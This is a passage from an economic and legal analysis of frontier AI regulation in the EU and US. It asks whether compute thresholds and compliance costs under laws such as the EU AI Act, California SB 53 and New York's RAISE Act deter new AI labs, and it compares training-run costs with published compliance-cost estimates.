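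But followers sell a product whose price is falling fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests has fallen about 13-fold a year. They tracked the cheapest model that could reach a given score on each of five tests over time. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of doctoral-level science questions cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The cost falls fastest at first, by 66% a quarter, and slows to 32% a quarter after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competitors arrive.

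Roodman and Bye measured the cost of using a model, not of training one, so the falling prices they found don't prove that frontier training is getting easier to enter. Lower prices are very good for a startup that builds products on other companies' models, but they both help and hurt a company that trains its own. On the average trend, if a newcomer needs a year to match today's best model, customers will by then be able to buy the same performance for about a thirteenth of today's price. The newcomer's cost of serving them will have fallen too, but the company will have only a short time to recover its research spending before the price falls again.

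### Which companies could a rule keep out?

Suppose a newcomer expects a model to bring in R dollars after the cost of serving customers, and entering the market costs F. The company enters if R is greater than F. If a rule adds a compliance cost C, R must be greater than F + C, so the rule changes the decision only if R is more than F but no more than F + C.

For a hypothetical lab that needs $2 billion to enter, the first year's $200,000 audit fee would change the decision to enter only if the lab expected revenue between $2 billion and $2.0002 billion. The fee would not affect a lab that expected $3 billion, which would still enter, or one that expected $1.5 billion, which would stay out regardless. The fee would be much smaller than the error in any founder's revenue forecast. The same reasoning applies if the obstacle is cash rather than profit, with the amount investors will put up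 replacing expected revenue.

A rule that delayed a release could cost a company far more than the fees it imposed, because a new model loses its advantage within months. C should then include the lost sales. A one-quarter delay would use up much of the time in which a frontier lab can charge a premium, and a newcomer without other products would have no income while it waited.

A modest compliance cost is more likely to deter followers, which train models behind the frontier, than frontier labs. Only a few organizations could raise the tens of billions of dollars needed to challenge the leaders, and an audit would add little to their costs. Many more companies could raise a few hundred million dollars to train a follower model, so there are probably more that can only just afford it. How much a compute threshold could reduce entry therefore depends heavily on whether followers have to train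 above it.

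## Which developers does a compute threshold catch?

Lawmakers have mostly chosen one of two thresholds, 10²⁵ operations in the European Union and 10²⁶ in the United States. The leading labs train well above both, so the tenfold difference matters mainly to the developers behind them. Several laws also contain a size test, such as a revenue minimum, that exempts smaller companies from some or all of the duties.

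| Rule | Compute threshold | Size test or cost condition | Main duties | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023) | 10²⁶ | None | Tell the government about training, security and safety tests | Rescinded January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | Evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, prevent theft | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
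| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10²⁶ | Training cost above $100 million | Safety plan, means of shutting the model down, annual audit | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Report on each new model, incident reports; above the revenue line, a published safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ | As in California | Much as in California | Takes effect January 2027 |
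| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | As in California | As in California, plus an annual outside audit above the revenue line | Takes effect January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ | Two higher tiers, by revenue and AI spending | Report on each new model; higher tiers add a framework, audits and outside verification | Bill, not passed |

A new lab that crosses 10²⁶ in California therefore owes the lighter duties whatever its revenue. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's RAISE Act originally counted a developer as large if it had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, according to JD Supra. That test would have covered a well-funded lab with no customers. The amendment replaced it with California's revenue test and cut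 the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois was the first state to require outside audits, according to Latham & Watkins's *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the federal bill, sets its middle tier much lower. A frontier developer counts as large if, over the previous 36 months, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. The top tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Over 36 months at its early 2025 pace, Z.ai would take in about $160 million and spend $1.1 billion on research computing alone. If it trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, it would be a large developer under the federal bill but not under the state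 laws.

The bill would also stop states from imposing duties of this kind. A *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge any state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a September Senate draft that combined an override with a power to block unsafe models. None of these proposals has become law. Saxena's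 *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September. On November 19 Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, but the full text was still to come, according to Targeted News Service. The state laws still stand, and the federal figures above may change.

EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations poses "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply. For those two years, new models carry duties that older ones don't, which fits even Stigler's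 narrow definition of a barrier to entry. The advantage to established developers is small, though, because labs replace their models so often.

The EU also has a much lower, less discussed threshold of 10²³ operations. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than that and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Its developer must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and summarize the training data, although open-weight models are exempt from some of this. These duties are lighter than those at 10²⁵ operations, but they apply to companies that will never use close to that much compute.

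### Who is above the thresholds

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models, from 12 developers, that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI trained 23 of the models, and Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco trained one each. Three smaller companies trained the other six: Mistral in France, Inflection AI in the United States, and Z.ai.

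At least one startup has trained a model at the scale of the European threshold, so the defenders' claim that no startup does is wrong for that threshold. Inflection reported using 10²⁵ operations to train Inflection-2 in 2023, when it had about 70 employees. It was small in headcount and revenue, but it had raised $1.3 billion that year. Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024.

The claim held up better at 10²⁶. Only two models on the list exceeded that threshold: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6×10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5×10²⁶, an Epoch AI estimate labeled speculative. Both companies are young, but neither is small.

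These counts are uncertain because many developers don't disclose how much compute they used. Epoch AI found another 22 models that might have crossed 10²⁵. It inferred some models' compute from their test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tried it on models whose compute was known. For example, it put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5×10²⁵, above the European threshold, when the true figure was 7.9×10²⁴. A regulator would have the same difficulty with a developer that didn't disclose its compute.

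*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will cross each threshold. It assumes that the computing power used for AI will grow about 4.1-fold a year, and that 40% of it will go to training released models, falling to 30% from 2027. It then divides the training compute among models of different sizes in roughly the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives the median forecast for the total number of models released by the end of each year, with 90% intervals.

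| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10²⁶ | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10²⁷ | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) similarly projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 (10 to 80 across scenarios) and more than 200 by 2030. Both forecasts extrapolate from the same Epoch AI database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

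Both also count models, while a law imposes its costs on companies. The 12 developers on Epoch AI's list had trained an average of nearly three models each. If that ratio held, Kumar and Manning's medians for 2028 would mean about 60 developers above 10²⁵ and 30 above 10²⁶, worldwide. The true numbers are probably lower, since the model counts are cumulative and the established labs keep adding models. Some of the developers will be Chinese companies that sell only in China, where American and European rules don't apply. Sacks's warning that a threshold of 10²⁵ will "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" seems inconsistent with these figures, unless the law also covers companies that modify other people's models. Kumar and Manning left those companies out.

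Their forecast can't show whether the newcomers will be small. They assumed, rather than found, that more developers would train at the largest scales, citing the arrival of xAI, Inflection and Mistral.

### What it costs to reach them

The cost of a training run depends on how fast the chips work and what an hour of their time costs. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, but in practice a training run gets around 40% of that, or 4×10¹⁴. The time needed to reach 10²⁶ is then

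10²⁶ ÷ (4×10¹⁴) = 2.5×10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour this costs $139 million, and reaching 10²⁵ costs a tenth as much, about $14 million. DeepSeek used the same hourly price when it reported that training its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours and cost $5.6 million. That works out at roughly a third of the European threshold.

The $2 price is a few years old. At the end of 2025, OpenAI ran the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s on 1.9 gigawatts. At that ratio, and at Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 million per megawatt a year, a company that owns its data centers pays about $9,500 a year for each H100-equivalent, or $1.08 an hour if the hardware is never idle. A newcomer on a short-term contract will pay more, possibly much more, so the table includes a hypothetical price of $4. The last column assumes that a dollar buys 30% more computing each year.

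| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10²⁵ now | Cost of 10²⁶ now | Cost of 10²⁶ in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.08 | $7.5 million | $75 million | $20 million |
| $2 | $14 million | $139 million | $37 million |
| $4 | $28 million | $278 million | $75 million |

The formula gives plausible results for past models. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1×10²⁵ operations, which would cost $29 million at $2 per chip-hour. Cottier and colleagues estimated $40 million for a run on older chips.

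These figures cover only the final training run. The labs that Denain and Wu studied spent several times as much on research computing as a whole, so a company with exactly $75 million could not expect to train a good model at 10²⁶. Many venture-backed startups could afford a final run at 10²⁵, but one at 10²⁶ still takes a company that has raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Reaching the EU's lower threshold of 10²³ costs between $75,000 and $280,000, which a small company could pay from an ordinary seed round.

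### Building on someone else's model

Whether a compute threshold reaches a few dozen companies or thousands could depend on how the law treats fine-tuning.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third as much computing power as the original developer did. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3×10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, an open-weight model, with about 3.8×10²⁵ operations. A company modifying it would have to use about 1.3×10²⁵ more, costing about $18 million at $2 per chip-hour, before it took on those duties. A startup that adapts the model to legal drafting will use far less than that.

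California's rule is harder to interpret when one company fine-tunes another's model. Under SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a model's compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This stops a lab from staying below the threshold by splitting one big run into several smaller ones. But it could mean either that the second company counts only its own computing or that the modified model inherits the original's total. Under the broader reading, a startup that spent $1,000 adapting an open-weight model of 2×10²⁶ operations would have trained a frontier model. It would have to publish a transparency report, but would need to publish a safety framework only if its revenue exceeded $500 million.

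Under New York's law, companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That exclusion protects a startup that pays for access to Claude or GPT, but it may not protect one that fine-tunes a model, because fine-tuning changes the model itself. The FRONTIER Act has nearly the same wording as California's law, and would give a new official in the Commerce Department 180 days to decide which modifications count as substantial.

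SB 1047 was clearer than any of these. Fine-tuning a covered model would have produced a new covered model only if it took at least 3×10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Legislators could easily copy that rule. The ambiguity did little harm while open-weight models were small, and neither of the two models above 10²⁶ on Epoch AI's 2025 list was open-weight. If open-weight models stay only months behind the best proprietary ones, many of them will soon cross 10²⁶, and every company that fine-tunes one will need legal advice on whether it counts as "the developer".

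### Is compute a good proxy?

Training compute is a weaker indicator of a model's abilities than it used to be, because a developer that distills a stronger model can get much of its ability with far less computing. To address this, New York's legislators originally covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. The definition now in the law depends only on the 10²⁶ threshold, and California never had a distillation clause.

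Better algorithms have a similar effect. Epoch AI estimated from DeepSeek-V2's test scores that its training took 4.6×10²⁴ operations, but DeepSeek had used only 1.0×10²⁴. Conversely, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any previous model, yet it was not markedly better than smaller models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 get some of their ability from the computing used for each answer, so Epoch AI didn't try to infer their training compute from their scores.

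Compute is also a crude measure of a company's size. Inflection had two models among the 33 that Epoch AI was confident about, while Microsoft and Amazon had none.

Supporters of thresholds know most of this. Kumar and Manning cite the governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who regard training compute as only a first filter. Compute is easy to measure, and developers know roughly how much they will use before training begins, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. Laws based on compute can therefore apply before a model is finished. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that SB 53 covers anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. The EU's two-week notification period can begin before a model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP.

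This is a good defense of the European threshold, which works as a first filter. A developer can contest the result, and the European Commission can add models that the filter missed. The Commission has indicated that a model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive in adding it. The defense fits the American state laws less well, because their threshold determines who is a frontier developer, and a company with a large but harmless model has no comparable way to contest that status. This matters less while the duties on companies with revenue below $500 million are little more than reporting.

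### Do fixed thresholds drift down to small companies?

Ng objected that ever smaller companies would cross a fixed threshold. Past experience suggests that the number of models above such a threshold can grow very quickly. In 2020 only two models had taken more than 10²³ operations to train, but developers released over 40 at that scale in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models*. By May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 such models. Four models had passed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2023, and about 24 had by the end of 2024.

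Ng's argument depends on the cost of reaching a compute threshold, which falls more slowly than the threshold falls behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that the compute of the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, so a threshold that starts at the frontier is a tenth of it within 17 months. If a dollar buys 30% more computing each year, reaching 10²⁶ operations will take almost nine years to become as cheap as reaching 10²⁵ is now. Kumar and Manning use a projection in which chips become 65% more efficient each year. Even if chip prices did not rise and customers received all of that gain, the same fall in cost would take four and a half years.

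Over the next few years, most new models above 10²⁶ operations will probably come from companies that increase their spending. They will include the leading labs' cheaper models and models from the labs that follow them. If the leaders train at about 10²⁷ operations, a lab with a tenth of their computing power already trains at about 10²⁶ and will have to go higher to keep its place. A compute threshold will catch these followers because they are trying to keep up, well before cheaper chips alone bring anyone above it. An efficient lab could stay below the threshold for longer by relying on distillation and better algorithms, as DeepSeek did with V3 in 2024.

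Lawmakers would have to raise a threshold by about 30% a year to keep the cost of reaching it steady, and fivefold a year to keep it the same distance behind the frontier. SB 1047 would have kept the cost steady automatically, because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. At $1.08 per chip-hour, $100 million already buys 1.3×10²⁶ operations, and after five years of 30% gains it would buy 4.9×10²⁶.

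Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest model so far. Their median forecast is a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, though the 90% intervals run from 6 to 35. Such a rule would keep the regulator's workload stable and would rarely catch a small company. But a model doesn't become safer when someone else trains a bigger one. If 10²⁶ operations are enough to make a model that can help design a biological weapon, they will still be enough when the leading developers are using 10²⁸.

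The laws differ in how easily officials can change the threshold. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold without new legislation, but has left it at 10²⁵. In November 2025 the CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the EU's package of digital reforms had not raised the "outdated compute threshold" (Euronews, 2025). Those companies will be above any plausible threshold, so they may have wanted a higher one to exempt their smaller models. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

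The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to review its threshold at least every two years, taking into account more efficient algorithms and the falling cost of training. The department could raise the threshold but not lower it. If officials use that power, the bill would address Ng's objection better than any law now in force. But a company that trained below 10²⁶ could count on staying outside the federal rules, even if better algorithms made its models as dangerous as the largest ones are today.

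## How large are compliance costs beside the cost of training?

At $2 per chip-hour, a lab that trains a model with 10²⁶ operations pays about $139 million for the final run, before any compliance costs. Estimates of what compliance adds range from less than 0.1%, for a company that has invested €2 billion in a model, to 17%, for a company that has spent €170,000 on a piece of software. People quote both figures in arguments about frontier AI.

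### What developers must do, and how often

| Duty | Where | Who owes it | When the cost arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write and publish a safety framework | California, New York, Illinois | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Once, then a yearly review |
| Summarize the risks of using models inside the company | California, New York | Same | Every three months |
| Hire an outside auditor | Illinois | Same | Yearly from 2028 |
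| File a statement of owners and addresses | New York | Same | Every two years |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | California, New York, Illinois | Same | Per model |
| Publish basic facts about a model | California, New York, Illinois | Every frontier developer | Per model |
| Report serious safety incidents | California, New York, Illinois | Every frontier developer | Per incident |
| Adopt a copyright policy | EU | Developers above 10²³ operations | Once, with updates |
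| Document the model and summarize its training data | EU | Developers above 10²³, with some exemptions for open-weight models | Per model |
| Evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, prevent theft | EU | Developers above 10²⁵ | Per model, with continuing work |

California requires little of a frontier developer with revenue below $500 million. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the developer must publish seven facts about each new model: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use. A small lab could probably write this in a day. The developer must also report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, so it needs an employee who can recognize such an incident.

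Larger developers have much more to write. Their frameworks must explain how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what they do about that risk, and how they protect unreleased models from theft. They must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. But they can use a system card, the technical report that leading labs already publish with a new model, in place of a separate transparency report. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue minimum at $100 million and required independent audits from 2030. Legislators raised the minimum and dropped the audits to satisfy opponents.

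The expensive duties in state law depend on a revenue test, so they fall on companies that can easily pay for them. EU law has no such test, so a small company that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations owes the same basic duties as Google.

### The lowest estimate

The best-known estimate for large models comes from The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (December 2023) put compliance costs at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations. The memo estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b, a draft provision from the European Parliament, while negotiators were still settling the text of the AI Act.

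It assumed that a developer would need five extra employees, paid San Francisco salaries, for three months to evaluate a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, and a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute. Outside evaluators would charge $3,000 a day, and the chance of having to repeat their evaluation would rise from 10% for the smallest model to 90% for the largest. Documentation and quality management would cost a flat €360,000.

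| Training compute | Compliance cost | Total investment | Share of investment | Share of a final run at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €0.82 million | €61 million | 1.34% | 64% |
| 10²⁵ | €0.98 million | €234 million | 0.42% | 7.6% |
| 10²⁶ | €1.41 million | €1,993 million | 0.07% | 1.1% |

The last column, which is not in the memo, compares the same compliance costs with the cost of renting chips for the final run alone, at the memo's exchange rate of about $1.08 per euro. Its shares are much higher than the memo's because The Future Society counted the full purchase price of the chips, which can still be used after the run. It argued that capital is the real obstacle for a new lab, and that cloud companies often had too few chips in one place to rent out for a frontier run. That was a fair argument in 2023, but OpenAI and Anthropic now rent most of their hardware.

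The memo also uses a wage bill of €41 million for every size of model, half of what OpenAI spent on staff in 2022. For the smallest model, wages make up two-thirds of the investment. A startup with 20 employees would have a far smaller wage bill, so compliance would take more than 1.34% of its budget. The last column overstates the share taken by compliance because it counts only the cost of the final run, and no lab can produce a good model by paying for that alone.

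The Future Society's estimate of roughly a million euros per model is a useful starting point, but it doesn't measure the cost of the present law. The Future Society called its figures back-of-the-envelope calculations. It described Article 28b as the heaviest set of duties then under discussion, but nobody had written the technical standards yet, so it had to guess how much testing regulators would accept. The final law also requires companies to report serious incidents, which Article 28b did not.

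### Where the 17% comes from

Before proposing the AI Act, the European Commission hired researchers to estimate its cost. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, imagined an average AI application that cost €170,000 to develop. They listed the tasks the law would require, such as checking training data and keeping records, and estimated how long each would take. At €32 an hour, the work came to €10,977 a year. Extra data, security testing and a fifth of one employee's time brought the total to €29,277, or 17% of the development cost.

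This estimate covers only high-risk systems, which the law singles out because of how they are used, such as software that helps decide which students a school admits. It also assumes that the company was not already doing any of the required work. Three of the researchers, Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung, stressed both limits in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). They had assumed that about 10% of AI systems would be high-risk. They had also calculated that the cost would be about 36% lower by 2025, after allowing for learning and for work that companies would do anyway. That would reduce the 17% to 11%.

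The researchers calculated the 17% by adding up hours of work and dividing their cost by €170,000, so a company cannot apply it as a rate to a larger budget. Seventeen percent of a $139 million training run would be about $24 million, enough to employ almost 80 compliance specialists at $300,000 each, and the study does not imply that a frontier lab would need that many.

Scaling up the percentage gives absurd results even for an ordinary software company. In *The AI Act*, Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues modeled a company with 150 employees, 50 of them developers, and revenue of €23.2 million. When they scaled up the 2021 study's costs in proportion to revenue, compliance required about €4 million a year and the equivalent of 71 full-time employees, more than the company had developers. When they priced the software and work that the law would require, the cost fell to about €300,000,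 or 1.3% of revenue, and the staff to fewer than three.

The 17% figure spread anyway. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* announced a Center for Data Innovation report that, according to CEPS, applied the figure to all AI spending. Researchers still cite it, usually with some of the original caution. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) gives it as a maximum for the systems that the law affects, and Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, write "up to 17%" without mentioning that it covers only high-risk systems. A January 2026 commentary in Fortune attributed "approximately 17 percent" to industry estimates and used it as evidence against American state laws.

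The same commentary opens by misreporting the costs of PerceptIn, a self-driving startup. It says PerceptIn budgeted $10,000 for American AI rules and ended up paying $344,000 per project. Both figures come from *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (Wu and Liu, 2023), by PerceptIn's then chief operating officer and chief executive, which describes projects in China, Europe and Japan. The $10,000 was the budget for a pilot in one European city, which cost $200,000, and the $344,000 was the average for a deployment project. The Japanese project cost $500,000, partly for marketing campaigns to win officials' confidence.

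Fortune's figures on a startup's falling profit margin also come from Wu and Liu, who calculated them for an imaginary company with $2 million in revenue. Fortune credits Harvard Kennedy School researchers, apparently because the Kennedy School Review published a version of the article.

### Small companies with high-risk products

Another common claim, that the AI Act will cost a small company up to €400,000, has the same source as the 17%. A maker of high-risk AI must have a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing and checking its products. Renda and colleagues estimated that a company with 100 employees and no such system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and get one product approved, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. The €400,000 is roughly the upper estimate of €330,000 plus one year of maintenance. A second product would cost much less,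 because the company would already have the system.

They also estimated the cost for smaller companies, by treating half of the setup costs as fixed and the other half as proportional to the number of employees. They treated the yearly maintenance as entirely fixed, since most of it pays one full-time employee. For a company without a quality management system, their figures imply a first-year cost of

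€167,000 to €236,000 + (€97,000 to €166,000) × employees/100.

A company with 10 employees would pay about €177,000 to €252,000, roughly two-thirds as much as a company with 100 employees. That is about €18,000 to €25,000 per employee, compared with €2,600 to €4,000 at the larger company. But the calculation assumes a split between fixed and proportional costs, and its figures for 100 employees came from a single expert. It therefore illustrates how a fixed cost burdens small companies but doesn't establish the size of that cost.

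Opponents of the law give higher numbers. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* puts the initial cost for a company with 50 employees at €320,000 to €600,000, while Renda and colleagues estimated €216,000 to €319,000 for the whole first year.

These figures are all for companies that sell AI for sensitive uses, whether or not they train models, so they can't be used to estimate the cost of crossing a compute threshold.

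### Estimates for frontier developers

Governments have published little about what frontier AI rules cost companies to follow. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 covers costs to the state, such as operating a public computing cluster. No developer seems to have disclosed what it spends to comply with SB 53 or with the EU's Code of Practice, which describes how developers can meet the duties that start at 10²⁵ operations.

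The closest thing to an official American estimate of compliance costs is for a rule that never took effect. After the 2023 executive order on AI, the Commerce Department proposed that developers of the largest models report to it every quarter. Rinehart (2025) explains in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that the department expected the work to take 5,000 hours a year across as many as 15 companies, or 333 hours each. Three trade groups objected that this estimate was far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company.

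Official estimates of paperwork have a poor record, with errors in both directions. Rinehart cites a federal review of 200 estimates that found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. Rinehart instead asked language models how many hours complying with the Commerce Department's rule would take in the first year. ChatGPT estimated 280, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140.

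AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* used a similar method to estimate that the RAISE Act would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours of work in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $300 an hour, a high price for work that a company's own staff could mostly do, the first year would cost $321,000 to $843,000, or 0.2% to 0.6% of a $139 million training run. These estimates are weak evidence and span a wide range because a language model produced them from the text of the law, without records of how long compliance actually took.

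### What $2 million a year would mean

Suppose complying with a law costs a developer $2 million a year, enough to pay five specialists $300,000 each and spend $500,000 on lawyers and outside evaluators. That total is more than The Future Society's estimate for its largest model and more than twice the highest figure for the RAISE Act.

If the developer trains one model a year and counts only the final run, $2 million in compliance costs adds 1.4% to a $139 million run at 10²⁶ operations and 14% to a $14 million run at 10²⁵. The 14% could arise only under EU law, because the state laws start at 10²⁶. Even above 10²⁶, the state laws would require so little of a company with revenue below $500 million that $2 million is far too high an estimate of its compliance costs.

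Compliance costs are a much smaller share of spending if the comparison includes the rest of a lab's research computing. Final runs took up about 12% of Z.ai's computing for research and development, according to Denain and Wu. At that ratio, a lab that spends $14 million on a final run spends about $117 million on all its research computing, and the $2 million compliance cost is 1.7% of that total. For a lab with a $139 million final run, it is 0.17%.

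Training several models a year also lowers the share, but only to a point. If A is the annual cost for the whole company, m the extra compliance cost of each model, R the cost of a run and n the number of models, then the share is

(A + n × m) ÷ (n × R) = A/(n × R) + m/R.

Suppose $1.2 million of the $2 million is an annual cost and the other $0.8 million recurs for each model. A lab that trains five models at $14 million each then spends $5.2 million on compliance, or 7.4% of the cost of its final training runs. The share can't fall below 0.8/14, or 5.7%, however many models the lab trains. An established lab with many models therefore has a modest advantage over a newcomer with one. It loses some of that advantage if it updates its models often, because California requires a new report for any substantially modified version.

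Even for a follower, $2 million looks small beside its actual budget. At Z.ai's pace in the first half of 2025, it would have been about 0.3% of the company's annual spending and 3.7% of its annual revenue. For Anthropic, it would have been 0.02% of spending and 0.04% of revenue that year. As fixed-cost theory predicts, the burden is heavier for the smaller company, with Z.ai's share of revenue more than 80 times Anthropic's. But Z.ai relied on investors to cover its losses, and adding 0.3% to its spending would hardly have changed how much it had to raise.

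### When several states regulate the same model

If California, New York and Illinois each imposed a separate cost of $2 million, a developer would pay $6 million, or 4.3% of a $139 million training run. The actual total would probably be much lower, because the laws overlap heavily. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the scope of the California and New York laws as identical. New York also copied California's wording for the safety framework and the transparency report, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A developer can publish one framework for both states. If the second and third laws each added 20% to the cost of the first, the total would be $2.8 million, or 2% of the run.

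Some of the extra work is unavoidable. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually gives them 15 days, so a company that operates in both states needs a process fast enough for New York. Large developers must also tell New York who owns 5% or more of the company and help fund the office that oversees them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Few companies are large enough to owe this fee, so each could pay a noticeable part of the office's budget. The Illinois audit has no equivalent in the other two states, but if it cost $200,000, it would add only 0.14% to the cost of the training run.

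The cost could grow if the states' rules diverge. New York's new office can add reporting requirements without a new law, so developers can't budget for them in advance. But both New York and California let officials accept compliance with federal rules in place of some state reporting duties, so a federal law could reduce the overlap even if it didn't override the states' laws.

### Interests and omissions

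Most of these estimates come from people with a stake in the answer. The Future Society wanted stricter rules and found that the cost was negligible. The Center for Data Innovation, which belongs to what Tech Monitor calls a "pro-industry US think tank", opposed the AI Act and estimated the cost at €31 billion. Wu and Liu were executives of a company that had struggled with regulators, and recommended a new kind of business that would handle compliance for startups. Banks overstated the cost of the Dodd–Frank Act, but that doesn't mean the lowest estimate for AI is correct.

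Renda and colleagues worked for the Commission, which had reason to want a low figure, but opponents of the law have used their results the most. The researchers left out fees for outside lawyers and consultants because these vary so much between companies. They acknowledged that waiting for approval could be a major cost but did not estimate it. The Future Society also left out the cost of delay.

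If a lab expects a new model to earn $60 million in its first year, a month's delay could cost it $5 million in sales, more than any of the compliance cost estimates for frontier developers. California's law imposes no waiting period. A developer can publish its report on the day it releases the model, so a large developer would lose time only if its own risk assessment ran late.

The cost of legal risk is harder to estimate. New York can fine a large developer up to $3 million for a repeat violation, and a developer commits a violation if it fails to follow its own published framework. Lawyers will therefore want to check every promise in the framework, and researchers may have to explain to them what the company can deliver. The fines are small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, but the work of avoiding them continues as long as the company releases models.

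Some estimates are too high because they include work that a lab would do anyway. The leading labs already test their models for dangerous abilities and publish the results, so a law that requires this adds little to their costs. A new lab without a safety team has to start from nothing, so the same rule can cost it more in absolute terms as well as relative to its budget.

Wage-based estimates also undervalue the time of people a company can't replace. PerceptIn had planned to spend 20 working days answering its European city's questions but spent 400, because every answer led to more questions. It recorded the engineers' time as research and development, so none of it appeared as a compliance cost. A new AI lab could have the same problem, because few people know how to run a large training project. The Future Society assumed that evaluating even the smallest model it considered would take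 five people three months. If a lab with ten researchers couldn't hire anyone for this and had to use five of its own, it would lose an eighth of its research time for the year.

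## Would licences and mandatory safeguards weigh more on newcomers?

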